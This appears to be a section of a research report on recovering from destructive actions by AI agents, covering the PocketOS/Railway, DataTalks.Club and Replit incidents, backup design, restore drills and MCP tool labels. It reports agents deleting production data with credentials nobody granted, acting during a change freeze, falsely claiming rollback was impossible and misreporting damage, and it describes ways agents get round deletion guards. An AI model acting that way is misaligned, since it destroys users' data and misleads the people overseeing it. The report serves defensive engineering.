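The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some recent customers who no longer had an account in the restored database.

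Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion but more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday and that the company restored the data 30 minutes later. Crane therefore spent most of the two days trying to reach someone who could start the recovery.

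On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour wait now covers the API too. It also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

### Where the two accounts differ

Crane wrote that the backups were gone because Railway stores them in the volume they back up. Railway's documentation supported this, warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says the call set off a cascading delete that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. Crane wrote before the recovery and could describe only what a customer could see. The data still existed, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help.

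Crane says that every Railway token has full power over an account and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but its design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Those narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token for the staging environment would have protected the database, but one for the production environment, which Crane may have needed to manage the domains, would probably still have allowed the deletion.

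When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything they have done. In the same reply, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. Instructions had also failed to prevent data loss in 2025, when Replit's agent wiped live data during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

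Another Railway customer had made the same API call 11 days before PocketOS, with a worse result. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer explains that two volumes were attached in the same place and the wrong one, which held the production data, was deleted. The customer asked for any snapshot Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. This customer had asked for help in a support thread, whereas Crane had tagged Railway's chief executive in a post that reached 6.8 million views within days. A company can't base a risk tier on a hidden copy that the provider may not look for.

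PocketOS would have lost far less that Friday if the API call had triggered the 48-hour wait, if the token had been unable to delete volumes, or if the company had kept a recent backup somewhere else. A company that wants to let agents delete things without approval needs all three safeguards, because an agent may bypass the wait, purge soft-deleted data, or destroy the backup along with the original.

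### Every route must pass through the soft deletion

In August 2025, eight months before the incident, Railway introduced a way to recover deleted volumes (Railway, 2025). A developer who tested it in the dashboard would have seen it work and wrongly concluded that it also covered deletions by the agent, which never used the dashboard.

Abdelwahab's statement after the repair that the problem can't happen again is true of the one API call, but two Railway customers lost production data by other routes in May 2026. One had replaced a volume and asked for help on Railway's forum (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The reply was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped volume. The other customer describes a command run inside the database, DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, which removes a group of tables and everything that depends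 on them (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). This customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, whereas this volume was intact and a valid command had run correctly.

| How the data is lost | What Railway offers since the change |
|---|---|
| Deleting the volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo it |
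| Deleting the volume through the API | 48 hours to undo it |
| Wiping the volume | Nothing, and the volume's own backups go too |
| Dropping tables inside the database | Only backups or point-in-time recovery that the customer turned on beforehand |

For an agent with the database password, the last row matters most. The simplest protection is to give the agent a database account that doesn't own the tables, because PostgreSQL lets only the owner or an administrator drop them. The customer who ran DROP SCHEMA suggested that Railway also install an event trigger by default, which is code that runs when someone changes the structure of a database. This one rejects any command that would drop something:

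```sql
CREATE FUNCTION block_drops() RETURNS event_trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Dropping objects needs an administrator';
END $$;

CREATE EVENT TRIGGER no_drops ON sql_drop
  EXECUTE FUNCTION block_drops();
```

The trigger blocks only one way of destroying data. DELETE and TRUNCATE can still empty a table, and an agent that connects as the database's administrator can switch the trigger off. The trigger will also block legitimate work, such as removing an old column, until an administrator disables it.

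On Mac, Windows and Linux desktops, the trash is a feature of the file manager, and the shell command rm doesn't use it. An agent that deletes files with rm therefore deletes them permanently, even on a machine where the user has long been able to recover deleted files.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the story may be wrong or incomplete. The speed is believable, though, and at about 470 files a second, a user who took five seconds to react would have lost more than 2,000.

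Developers sometimes replace rm with a command that moves files to the trash. This helps with the most common case, but an agent can also delete files with the find command or a short Python script, or empty a file by redirecting nothing into it, all without calling rm. An agent that meets an error may well try one of these next, without intending to evade anything. A snapshot of the disk before each shell command makes files recoverable however the agent deletes or empties them, as long as its user account can't delete snapshots.

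### The agent must not be able to purge

The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it but that was in a file it could read. A review of the permissions granted to the agent would have missed this danger. Developers therefore have to consider every credential the agent can reach, including those in old configuration files and saved logins on the same laptop. Running the agent in a container that holds only the project's files puts most of these credentials out of its reach.

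Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the disk. Abdelwahab says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but this is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent could run shell commands, so it could have used the stray token even with the MCP server installed.

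Deleting and purging should require different permissions. Relativity, which makes software for reviewing legal documents, keeps deleted workspaces for seven days in a recycle bin that only system administrators can open. An agent with an ordinary account could delete a workspace but not purge it. Roboflow lets its customers control who may trash or restore each kind of item, but it lets users empty the trash right away. Before relying on that trash for recovery, a company should log in with the agent's credentials and try to empty it.

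Backups need the same separation. According to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, the API that deletes volumes can also delete backups. It can lock a backup too, but the documentation describes the lock as a way to prevent expiry, which is different from preventing deletion. A program that can call both deletion functions can delete the backup and then the data.

An agent can sometimes destroy old versions without permission to purge them. In Amazon's S3, the lifecycle rules that remove old versions also apply to versions already in the bucket. An agent allowed to edit those rules, perhaps to reduce storage costs, could set old versions to expire after one day and lose a year of them without sending a delete request. Permission to change a retention period should therefore be treated like permission to purge. Some services also discard the oldest versions when they reach a limit,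 as Google Drive may do after 100 versions of a file, so an agent can destroy old versions there just by saving new ones.

Railway's 48-hour window is better protected. When a customer asked Railway to remove an unwanted volume immediately, the reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) was that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the window. This is annoying for customers who want a volume gone, but it also means that a confused agent can't persuade anyone to purge one early.

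Companies can get a similar guarantee from locked storage. S3's Object Lock keeps a version of a file for a fixed time. In governance mode, people with a special permission can still delete the version early. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it early or shorten the period, not even the account's most powerful user. In either mode, a plain delete request hides the file behind a delete marker but leaves the locked version in place. Unlike compliance mode, governance mode is enough only if the agent can't get the special permission, and PocketOS showed that this is harder to be sure of than it sounds.

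Azure Key Vault has an equivalent called purge protection. It prevents everyone, including people with the purge permission, from permanently removing a deleted vault or key before its retention period ends. Once a company has turned it on, nobody can turn it off.

Locks also preserve mistakes. If an agent writes 20 TB of useless files to a bucket with a one-year compliance lock, the company pays to store them for a year. If the files contain personal data that someone has the right to have erased, the company also has a legal problem. A lock should last about as long as the data needs to stay recoverable, which for most data is weeks.

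### Who can use the recovery copy?

An agent that can't purge often can't restore either. When someone deletes a Railway volume, Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, and that link is the only proper way to get the volume back.

In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), a customer who didn't know this describes accidentally deleting a database volume and trying to reattach it from the command line. Railway's tool showed the volume as attached and "Ready", with a scheduled deletion date. But the volume stayed frozen, and every attempt to read the files failed. The customer gave up on the data, which was only development data. Railway's automated support later explained that the link would have restored everything.

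An agent could make this mistake more easily than a person. It would read "attached" and "Ready", tell its user that it had repaired the damage, and leave the volume to expire two days later. The harness should treat the volume as lost until a program has read data from it.

As with the signed contract that only an administrator could restore, the deletion can be R1 only if the company treats an administrator as the acting party. Somebody then has to read that mailbox at weekends. The email's advantage over an ordinary trash folder is that it tells a person about the deletion immediately.

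### The copy must not share the fate of the original

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, one command removed both a database and its backups at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. The engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The site ran on AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a list of those it manages in a state file.

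On February 26, Grigorev had Claude Code run Terraform from a new laptop that didn't have the state file. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. Fortune (2026) calls this small setup mistake the root cause. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old laptop to compare them with. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would be cleaner to finish with terraform destroy, which removes everything listed in the state file. The old file listed the whole course platform.

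Grigorev's supervision didn't help, because he had read the announcement and still let the agent continue. Removing Terraform's resources with Terraform seemed logical to him.

The database held two and a half years of coursework. AWS had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. that day, but it deletes a database's automated backups along with the database unless the user chooses to keep them in the deletion request. Nothing intercepted the deletion, and the agent's credentials allowed it to delete the data and backups together. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the AWS bill. AWS then found a snapshot that customers can't see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

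Afterwards, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, put further copies in a versioned S3 bucket, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. With deletion protection on, AWS blocks any attempt to delete the database until someone switches the protection off, which alexeyondata points out can be done with one command. The setting will stop an agent that gives up when it is blocked, but a more persistent agent can switch the protection off and try again, unless that requires a credential it can't access. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

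Keeping backups in a separate cloud account protects them from any command that runs in the production account. It is safest for the backup account to fetch the data with read-only permission, because the production account then holds no credential for the backups that an agent could find. If the production account has to send the copies instead, it should be able to add new files but not delete or replace old ones. An agent can still reach the backups if it runs on a laptop where an administrator has saved the logins for both accounts.

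The backup account also needs its own encryption key. If the key belongs to the production account, someone who deletes it there makes the backup unreadable, even if the storage is locked.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends exporting the database every night to storage elsewhere, because only such a copy survives the deletion of the project or volume. However, its worked example creates the storage bucket inside the same Railway project. The guide's other option, a storage service outside Railway, protects against losing the project. An export is also worth making before restoring a backup, because the guide says that restoring removes all newer backups, although Railway's page on backups says they stay on the old volume.

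A separate copy helps only if it was made properly. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* after losing the finished edit a few weeks before the premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). TV4 investigated and says no AI was involved, blaming human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

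Nobody has published enough detail to show how the deletion happened or whose credentials made it possible. No one disputes that the backup failed, and that failure would have been just as damaging whether a person or an agent deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, puts the lost editing at hundreds of days of work. If the server had blocked deletion of the edit until it had confirmed a second copy, the failed backup would have triggered an error message that day.

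## Does recovery work when it is tried?

A surviving copy helps only if someone can restore it. Researchers have designed many ways for agents to roll back their actions but, as *Always-On Agents* points out, have almost never measured how well rollback works. Several studies from autumn 2026 begin to measure recovery by a fixed procedure (such as a backup script), by a person, and by the agent itself, with very different results.

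### Fixed procedures

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested standard database backups in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They wrote scripts that made 22 kinds of mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite with the minimum backups that each database's documentation describes. They had marked one row in 50 as protected to check for losses, and the restore procedures brought back every protected row.

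The restores didn't undo everything, though. One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account, which survived the restore on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered the shop's own databases but not the system tables that list the accounts. An administrator who checked only the shop's data would find it fully restored and leave an unauthorized account with full access. The researchers restored each backup either immediately or ten minutes later, so the trials don't show whether a month-old backup would have worked.

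Procedures that undo a single action were less reliable. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo steps for Git and SQLite. In eight of their scenarios, nobody else changed anything after the agent acted, and the undo restored the earlier state exactly in four of them: an ordinary commit, a fully staged file, a plain new table, and a row whose old value the harness had saved.

The other four left a difference. Three were described earlier: the commit whose undo lost Git's merge markers, the dropped table that left an internal table behind, and the update that SQLite's rollback command couldn't reverse. In the fourth, the user had staged one version of a file for the next Git commit and then kept editing it. After the agent unstaged the file, staging it again picked up the newer version instead of the one the user had chosen.

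The result shows that an undo command can work in the ordinary case and fail in a slightly different one. It doesn't mean that half of all undo commands fail, because Waghmare and Sufi chose these scenarios to probe particular weak points. They had drafted an R1 label for Git commits, and the merge trial showed that the label needs a condition.

They found the same thing with unsent text in a browser. Suppose an agent tidying a user's tabs closes one that contains a half-written complaint to an insurer. Whether the text comes back depends on the browser, how the page stores drafts and how the user reopens the tab.

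| How the page stores the draft | Reopen the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab in Safari | Open the address again in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Text box, temporary storage for that tab | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Text box, saved after every edit | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | Full draft | First edit only | First edit only |
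| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

In Chromium and Firefox, restarting the whole browser recovered less than reopening the tab. It brought back only what the page itself had saved in lasting storage. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test a restart in Safari. Each result comes from two short drafts, tried twice. Waghmare and Sufi automated the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not fully explain why Safari's results differed.

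A developer who tested only a plain text box in Chromium might conclude that it is harmless for an agent to close a tab. The agent could then destroy a long message in a webmail program's rich-text editor. Saving the draft after every edit was the only design that worked in all three browsers by either route.

### People using recovery features

People can adapt when a procedure fails, but public reports of their attempts at recovery aren't encouraging. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for accounts of people using recovery features in real work with 38 agent programs and found 128. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear.

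The features meant to restore an earlier state had the worst results. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the work in one of 27 reports, and rolling back did so in one of 15. One user of the programming agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Logs helped people recover fully in seven of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use the record of the agent's actions to diagnose the problem and repair it by hand.

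These figures aren't failure rates, because people file reports when something breaks, and 98 of the 128 cases rest only on GitHub issues. Hapuarachchi also counted at most one case for each feature of each program, no matter how often the feature had worked. The total includes approval prompts and sandboxes, which mostly prevent damage rather than repair it.

The famous incidents are biased the other way, toward successful recovery, because a dramatic rescue makes a good story. People got the data back after the deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, although DataTalks.Club and PocketOS each needed its provider's help. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach.

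### Can an agent return to where it was?

An agent that works by clicking and typing often has no undo tool, so it has to work out for itself how to restore the earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could do this on Linux and Windows desktops.

Comparing screenshots isn't enough to judge such a recovery. If the agent changed a hidden settings file, the screen may look the same while the program behaves differently. Bang and colleagues therefore asked whether the same later actions would give the same results:

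T(f(s), a) = s′

Here s is the state after the mistake, f(s) is the state the agent restores, and a is the action that originally came next. T gives the state that results from an action, and s′ is the state that followed when nothing had gone wrong.

To apply this test, the researchers recorded a model's actions on a task it had completed. They replayed the recording three times and kept it only if the task succeeded each time. They then stopped a replay partway through, made the model take a wrong step, and let it continue. Finally, they replayed the rest of the recording. They counted the recovery only if the task then succeeded and the restored screen almost exactly matched the original.

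The table shows how often the models went back on the Linux tasks without being asked, depending on how many steps they could take.

| Steps allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 26.98% | 17.85% | 12.04% | 7.26% | 0.86% |
| Up to 4 | 13.34% | 6.30% | 7.29% | 7.81% | 2.00% |
| Up to 5 | 8.76% | 5.81% | 6.12% | 12.31% | 0.86% |
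| Up to 10 | 6.37% | 5.15% | 5.29% | 7.82% | 1.44% |

The three strongest performers did worse with more steps, probably because a model with steps to spare carries on with its task, and the test gives credit only for returning to the earlier state. A model that corrects a wrong menu choice on the way to finishing has done nothing wrong, but it gets no credit. The low rates therefore show that agents rarely restore the earlier state unprompted, but agents may still be able to finish a task after a mistake.

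When the researchers asked the models to go back, the average success rate rose by 17.86 percentage points across the two systems. The request also included a picture of the state to restore and, in most versions, a history or summary of earlier steps, so some of the gain probably came from this information. A harness can supply both the request and the information, for example by saving a screenshot before each risky step and telling the agent to return to that point if something goes wrong.

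Asking didn't help every model. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically to operate computers, recovered in only 0% to 4.4% of short Linux tests across four settings, but in 14% to 20% on Windows. It was much better at ordinary tasks than Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller general model, but much worse at recovery. Bang and colleagues suspect that extensive training on completing tasks weakens a model's ability to return to an earlier state.

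A bad recovery can be worse than none. When another model detected errors and triggered recovery during complete Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs of each, chance could explain either change. But the researchers also saw a failed recovery cause trouble when one agent carried on as if a font menu were open while a terminal window covered the screen.

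All five models are now old, and current ones may recover better, but a company can't infer that from their scores on ordinary tasks. *Recovery-Bench*, an earlier test that started agents in the middle of failed runs, found that GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh tasks but much better in recovery.

### When the confirmation gets lost

Recovery can also mean finishing a task after a call fails, without doing anything twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents business tasks such as renewing a subscription or replicating stored files, and ran each task once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was that the service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived.

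Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the tasks they could complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7% of cases, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, resending a failed call up to three times, duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials, so a customer could pay for the same renewal twice.

An idempotency key, the label mentioned earlier that identifies a repeated request, can prevent this. The agent's software reuses the same key whenever it tries again, and the service stores the key along with the result. In PostgreSQL, a payment service could do it like this:

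```sql
CREATE TABLE charges (
  idempotency_key TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  subscription    TEXT NOT NULL,
  amount          NUMERIC NOT NULL
);

INSERT INTO charges VALUES ('renewal-99-december', 'sub_99', 1200)
ON CONFLICT (idempotency_key) DO NOTHING;
```

When the request first arrives, the database records the charge in a row with the request's key. If the confirmation is lost and the software sends the request again, the database already has a row with that key and adds nothing. The service returns the original result, so the agent receives confirmation that the renewal worked.

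A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it against its table. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every call that changed something, but only three of the 12 services checked them. On those three, the agents recovered every time with no duplicates. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. On three other services, repeating a call was harmless even without a key check. Git, for example, rejects a second tag with the same name. The remaining six had no protection, and on five of them a retry duplicated the effect every time.

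Larger commercial models did no better. Recovery rates in the table include only tasks that the model completed in its normal run.

| | Two small Llama models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in normal runs | 83.5% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Recovery with simple retries | 42.8% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Trials with duplicates, simple retries | 53.3% | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Recovery with keys, where services supported them | 53.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

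Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services check the keys. The two commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases, with no duplicates in 960 trials. In the 21 remaining failures, the model or its provider returned an error or an unusable response. This is strong evidence that the services, not the models, had caused most of the earlier failures.

The results look worse than Li's, in which the strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost. Li's models could check whether the action had worked before trying again, while UndoBench's retry method repeated the call after any error. Automatic retries also did harm in Li's tests, where the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the software silently retried failed requests. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries for any call that changes something and has no key.

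The harness can also create the key more safely than the agent can. When Li let agents attach keys to every such call, the agents did so in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

Sah and colleagues computed the key from the task, the tool and the details of the call, so identical calls within a task always got the same key. If a customer wanted two $50 gift cards, a service using such keys would sell only one. A harness can avoid this by giving each intended action its own number and reusing the number only for retries.

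Keys don't repair an action that stopped halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted changes midway in four multi-step tasks, such as starting a new version of a service and then moving traffic to it. Neither simple retries nor keys produced any recoveries. Checking the current state first worked in 26% of cases, all of them in the traffic task, where the agent could see that the new version was already running. In the Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next command, and the agent could see the problem but had no permitted way to fix it.

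### An agent's word is weak evidence

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. When Lemkin asked whether a rollback was possible, the agent said that it was not and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work".

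The agent could have looked this up. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature includes "any database changes". If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the data might have stayed lost even though it was recoverable. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent.

An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake and say a rollback is available when it isn't. In either case, it may be giving a plausible answer without having checked. The harness should query the backup service directly for its restore points and show them to the person who has to decide. It shouldn't base a call's risk tier on the agent's claim that the effects are recoverable.

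Agents' accounts of what they damaged aren't dependable either. Kaya and colleagues also had small models work on databases. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it never gave a usable explanation, usually because it ran out of turns before it could write a report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. Larger models may be more accurate, but someone recovering a database should start from the database's own log.

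### What a restore drill should measure

In a restore drill, a company deliberately damages a test copy of a system and then recovers it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) uses a simple sequence that companies could copy. The researchers take a snapshot, make one legitimate change, corrupt something, and restore. They report five results separately: whether the backup was available, whether the restored data matched exactly, whether an independent health check passed, how much work done since the snapshot was lost, and how long recovery took.

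Combining these results would hide important failures. Suppose a company runs 20 drills in which an agent deletes a customer's project, with these invented results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| The backup was available | 20 of 20 |
| The restored files matched the saved copy | 19 of 20 |
| The customer could open and use the project | 15 of 20 |
| Changes made after the snapshot survived | 12 of 20 |
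| Time to recover | Median 25 minutes, longest 6 hours |

The 95% success rate in the backup drills measures whether the files were restored, but only 75% of the restored projects were usable. In the earlier formula for expected loss, r is the chance that restoration works. With a 30-day window, r = 0.95 gave a loss of about $6 per call. If the company counts an unusable project as lost, r is 0.75 and the loss is about $26 per call, more than the $20 that remained with a careful approver.

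The drill should use the credentials and routes the agent has in real work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* compares ordinary damage with an attack that also destroys any backups within reach. It also compares backups stored under the agent's own account with protected ones. A company can run a similar test with one script that deletes the project and another that also deletes every copy it can find. The drill should also include half-finished changes, since most methods in UndoBench failed on them.

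Some drills should also test backups that are about to expire. If the trash keeps files for 30 days, that means restoring a file on day 29. Some drills should be unannounced, so that they measure how long people take to notice the data is gone as well as how quickly they can restore it.

*Always-On Agents* recommends scoring recovery against a stated objective. For example, a company might set a limit of ten minutes of lost work and one hour of downtime. Without a target set beforehand, people may call almost any recovery a success.

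A few successful drills are weak evidence that recovery is reliable. If 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that restoration works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. Those drills also need to vary in the files restored, the time of day and the people on duty, because restoring the same test file 59 times is effectively a single test.

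## When should a recoverable action skip approval?

A company that has tested its restores still has to decide whether a person should see each recoverable call before or after it runs. For R1, the class of calls whose effects someone can undo exactly, Waghmare and Sufi suggest "act, then notify", in which the agent makes the change and someone who can reverse it gets a notice.

### Why tell people afterwards?

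An approval prompt helps only if someone reads it. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably underreport this. One interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a fast agent.

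Records of code review show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine, but the study suggests habit and a growing workload as likely causes.

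Frequent prompts can also leave people with no protection, because people switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything. In 31, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do to the files. If a company drops the prompts for recoverable calls, the remaining prompts may be rare enough for people to read them.

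Interface designers have long preferred undo to warnings. A warning interrupts people while they are trying to finish something else, before they can see the result, whereas undo lets them judge the result itself. This argument is stronger for agents in that a user who didn't write the command has less idea what it will do, but weaker in that the user may never look at the result.

Many people already supervise agents this way. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they step in while the agent is working, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

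Writing rules in advance doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to software. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

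### Reasons to keep the prompt

Easy undo may make people careless. Three of the practitioners interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of those surveyed are more willing to grant permission there. This evidence is about sandboxes rather than undo, and relaxing is reasonable if the sandbox works. But people may also relax about calls the protection doesn't cover. For example, a Claude Code user who knows about checkpoints might stop reading requests to run shell commands, even though checkpoints don't track those commands.

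Carelessness also makes recovery less effective. In the earlier expected-loss example with a 30-day window, the loss was about $6 per call when people took five days on average to notice a mistake. If they stop checking and take ten days, the loss rises to about $11. Careless instructions would raise it further by causing more mistakes.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions separately by reversibility and impact, so an action that is easy to reverse can still rate as high-impact. An agent that disconnects a hospital's appointment system may be able to reconnect it in a minute, but patients could miss treatment if nobody notices for an hour.

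A middle option between asking every time and not asking is to make the prompts more informative. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how someone can roll the action back, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. A person facing ten requests could then spend most of their attention on the one that matters. But the obvious source of this information is the tool's developer, who would like the tool to interrupt people as little as possible.

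### What a tool can declare

The Model Context Protocol gives developers four labels for describing a tool's behavior, explained in a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the table, "client" means the program that runs the agent and connects it to tools.

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
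| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can destroy something rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat the output as untrusted |

The protocol assumes the worst about a tool with no labels. But none of the labels describes recovery, as this comparison of two file tools shows:

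```json
{
  "trash_file": {
    "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true, "openWorldHint": false
  },
  "delete_file": {
    "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true, "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

A cautious developer could reasonably give both tools the same four values, although only one destroys the file. Another developer might mark trash_file as non-destructive because nothing is lost for 30 days. When Waghmare and Sufi translate labels into their own classes, the first developer's labels put the trash tool in R3, where the agent must ask each time, and the second developer's labels put it in R1.

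To decide whether a call can skip approval, a client would need to know which other call reverses it, how long that second call will keep working, who may make it, and what it costs. Developers can put these details in a tool's written description, but a client can't rely on finding them there in a standard form.

MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal for a fifth label, reversibleHint, which would indicate whether someone can undo a tool's effects. This label would distinguish the two file tools above, but its value would be only yes or no, so a tool with a 30-second undo window would get the same value as one with a 90-day window.

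The bigger difficulty is that a server, the program that provides a tool, can label the tool read-only and delete files anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. The project's blog distinguishes a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which has to be true. A label that lets a deletion skip approval is a contract, so by the blog's reasoning the guarantee belongs in the software that controls permissions or runs the call, where the company can enforce it.

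### What developers declare in practice

Developers download the protocol's programming kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In September 2026, Trofimov and Novikov published a survey of how developers use the labels. Using a July 27 snapshot of the official registry, they asked all 9,234 remote servers in it for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

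A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one, which raised the overall labeling rates. Across all tools, 74% had at least one label and 61.7% had all four. Among other publishers' tools, the rates were 52.8% and 30.3%.

The label most relevant to risk, destructiveHint, was even less informative. Developers had filled it in for 65.8% of the tools, but its value means nothing on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of all tools had a value that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so their survey shows what developers declare but not how often those declarations are correct.

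In Waghmare and Sufi's comparison, described earlier, the labels differed from their registry of draft classes for 118 of 481 tools. The labels were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval.

| | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| The labels require approval, the registry doesn't | 41 |
| The registry requires approval, the labels don't | 20 |

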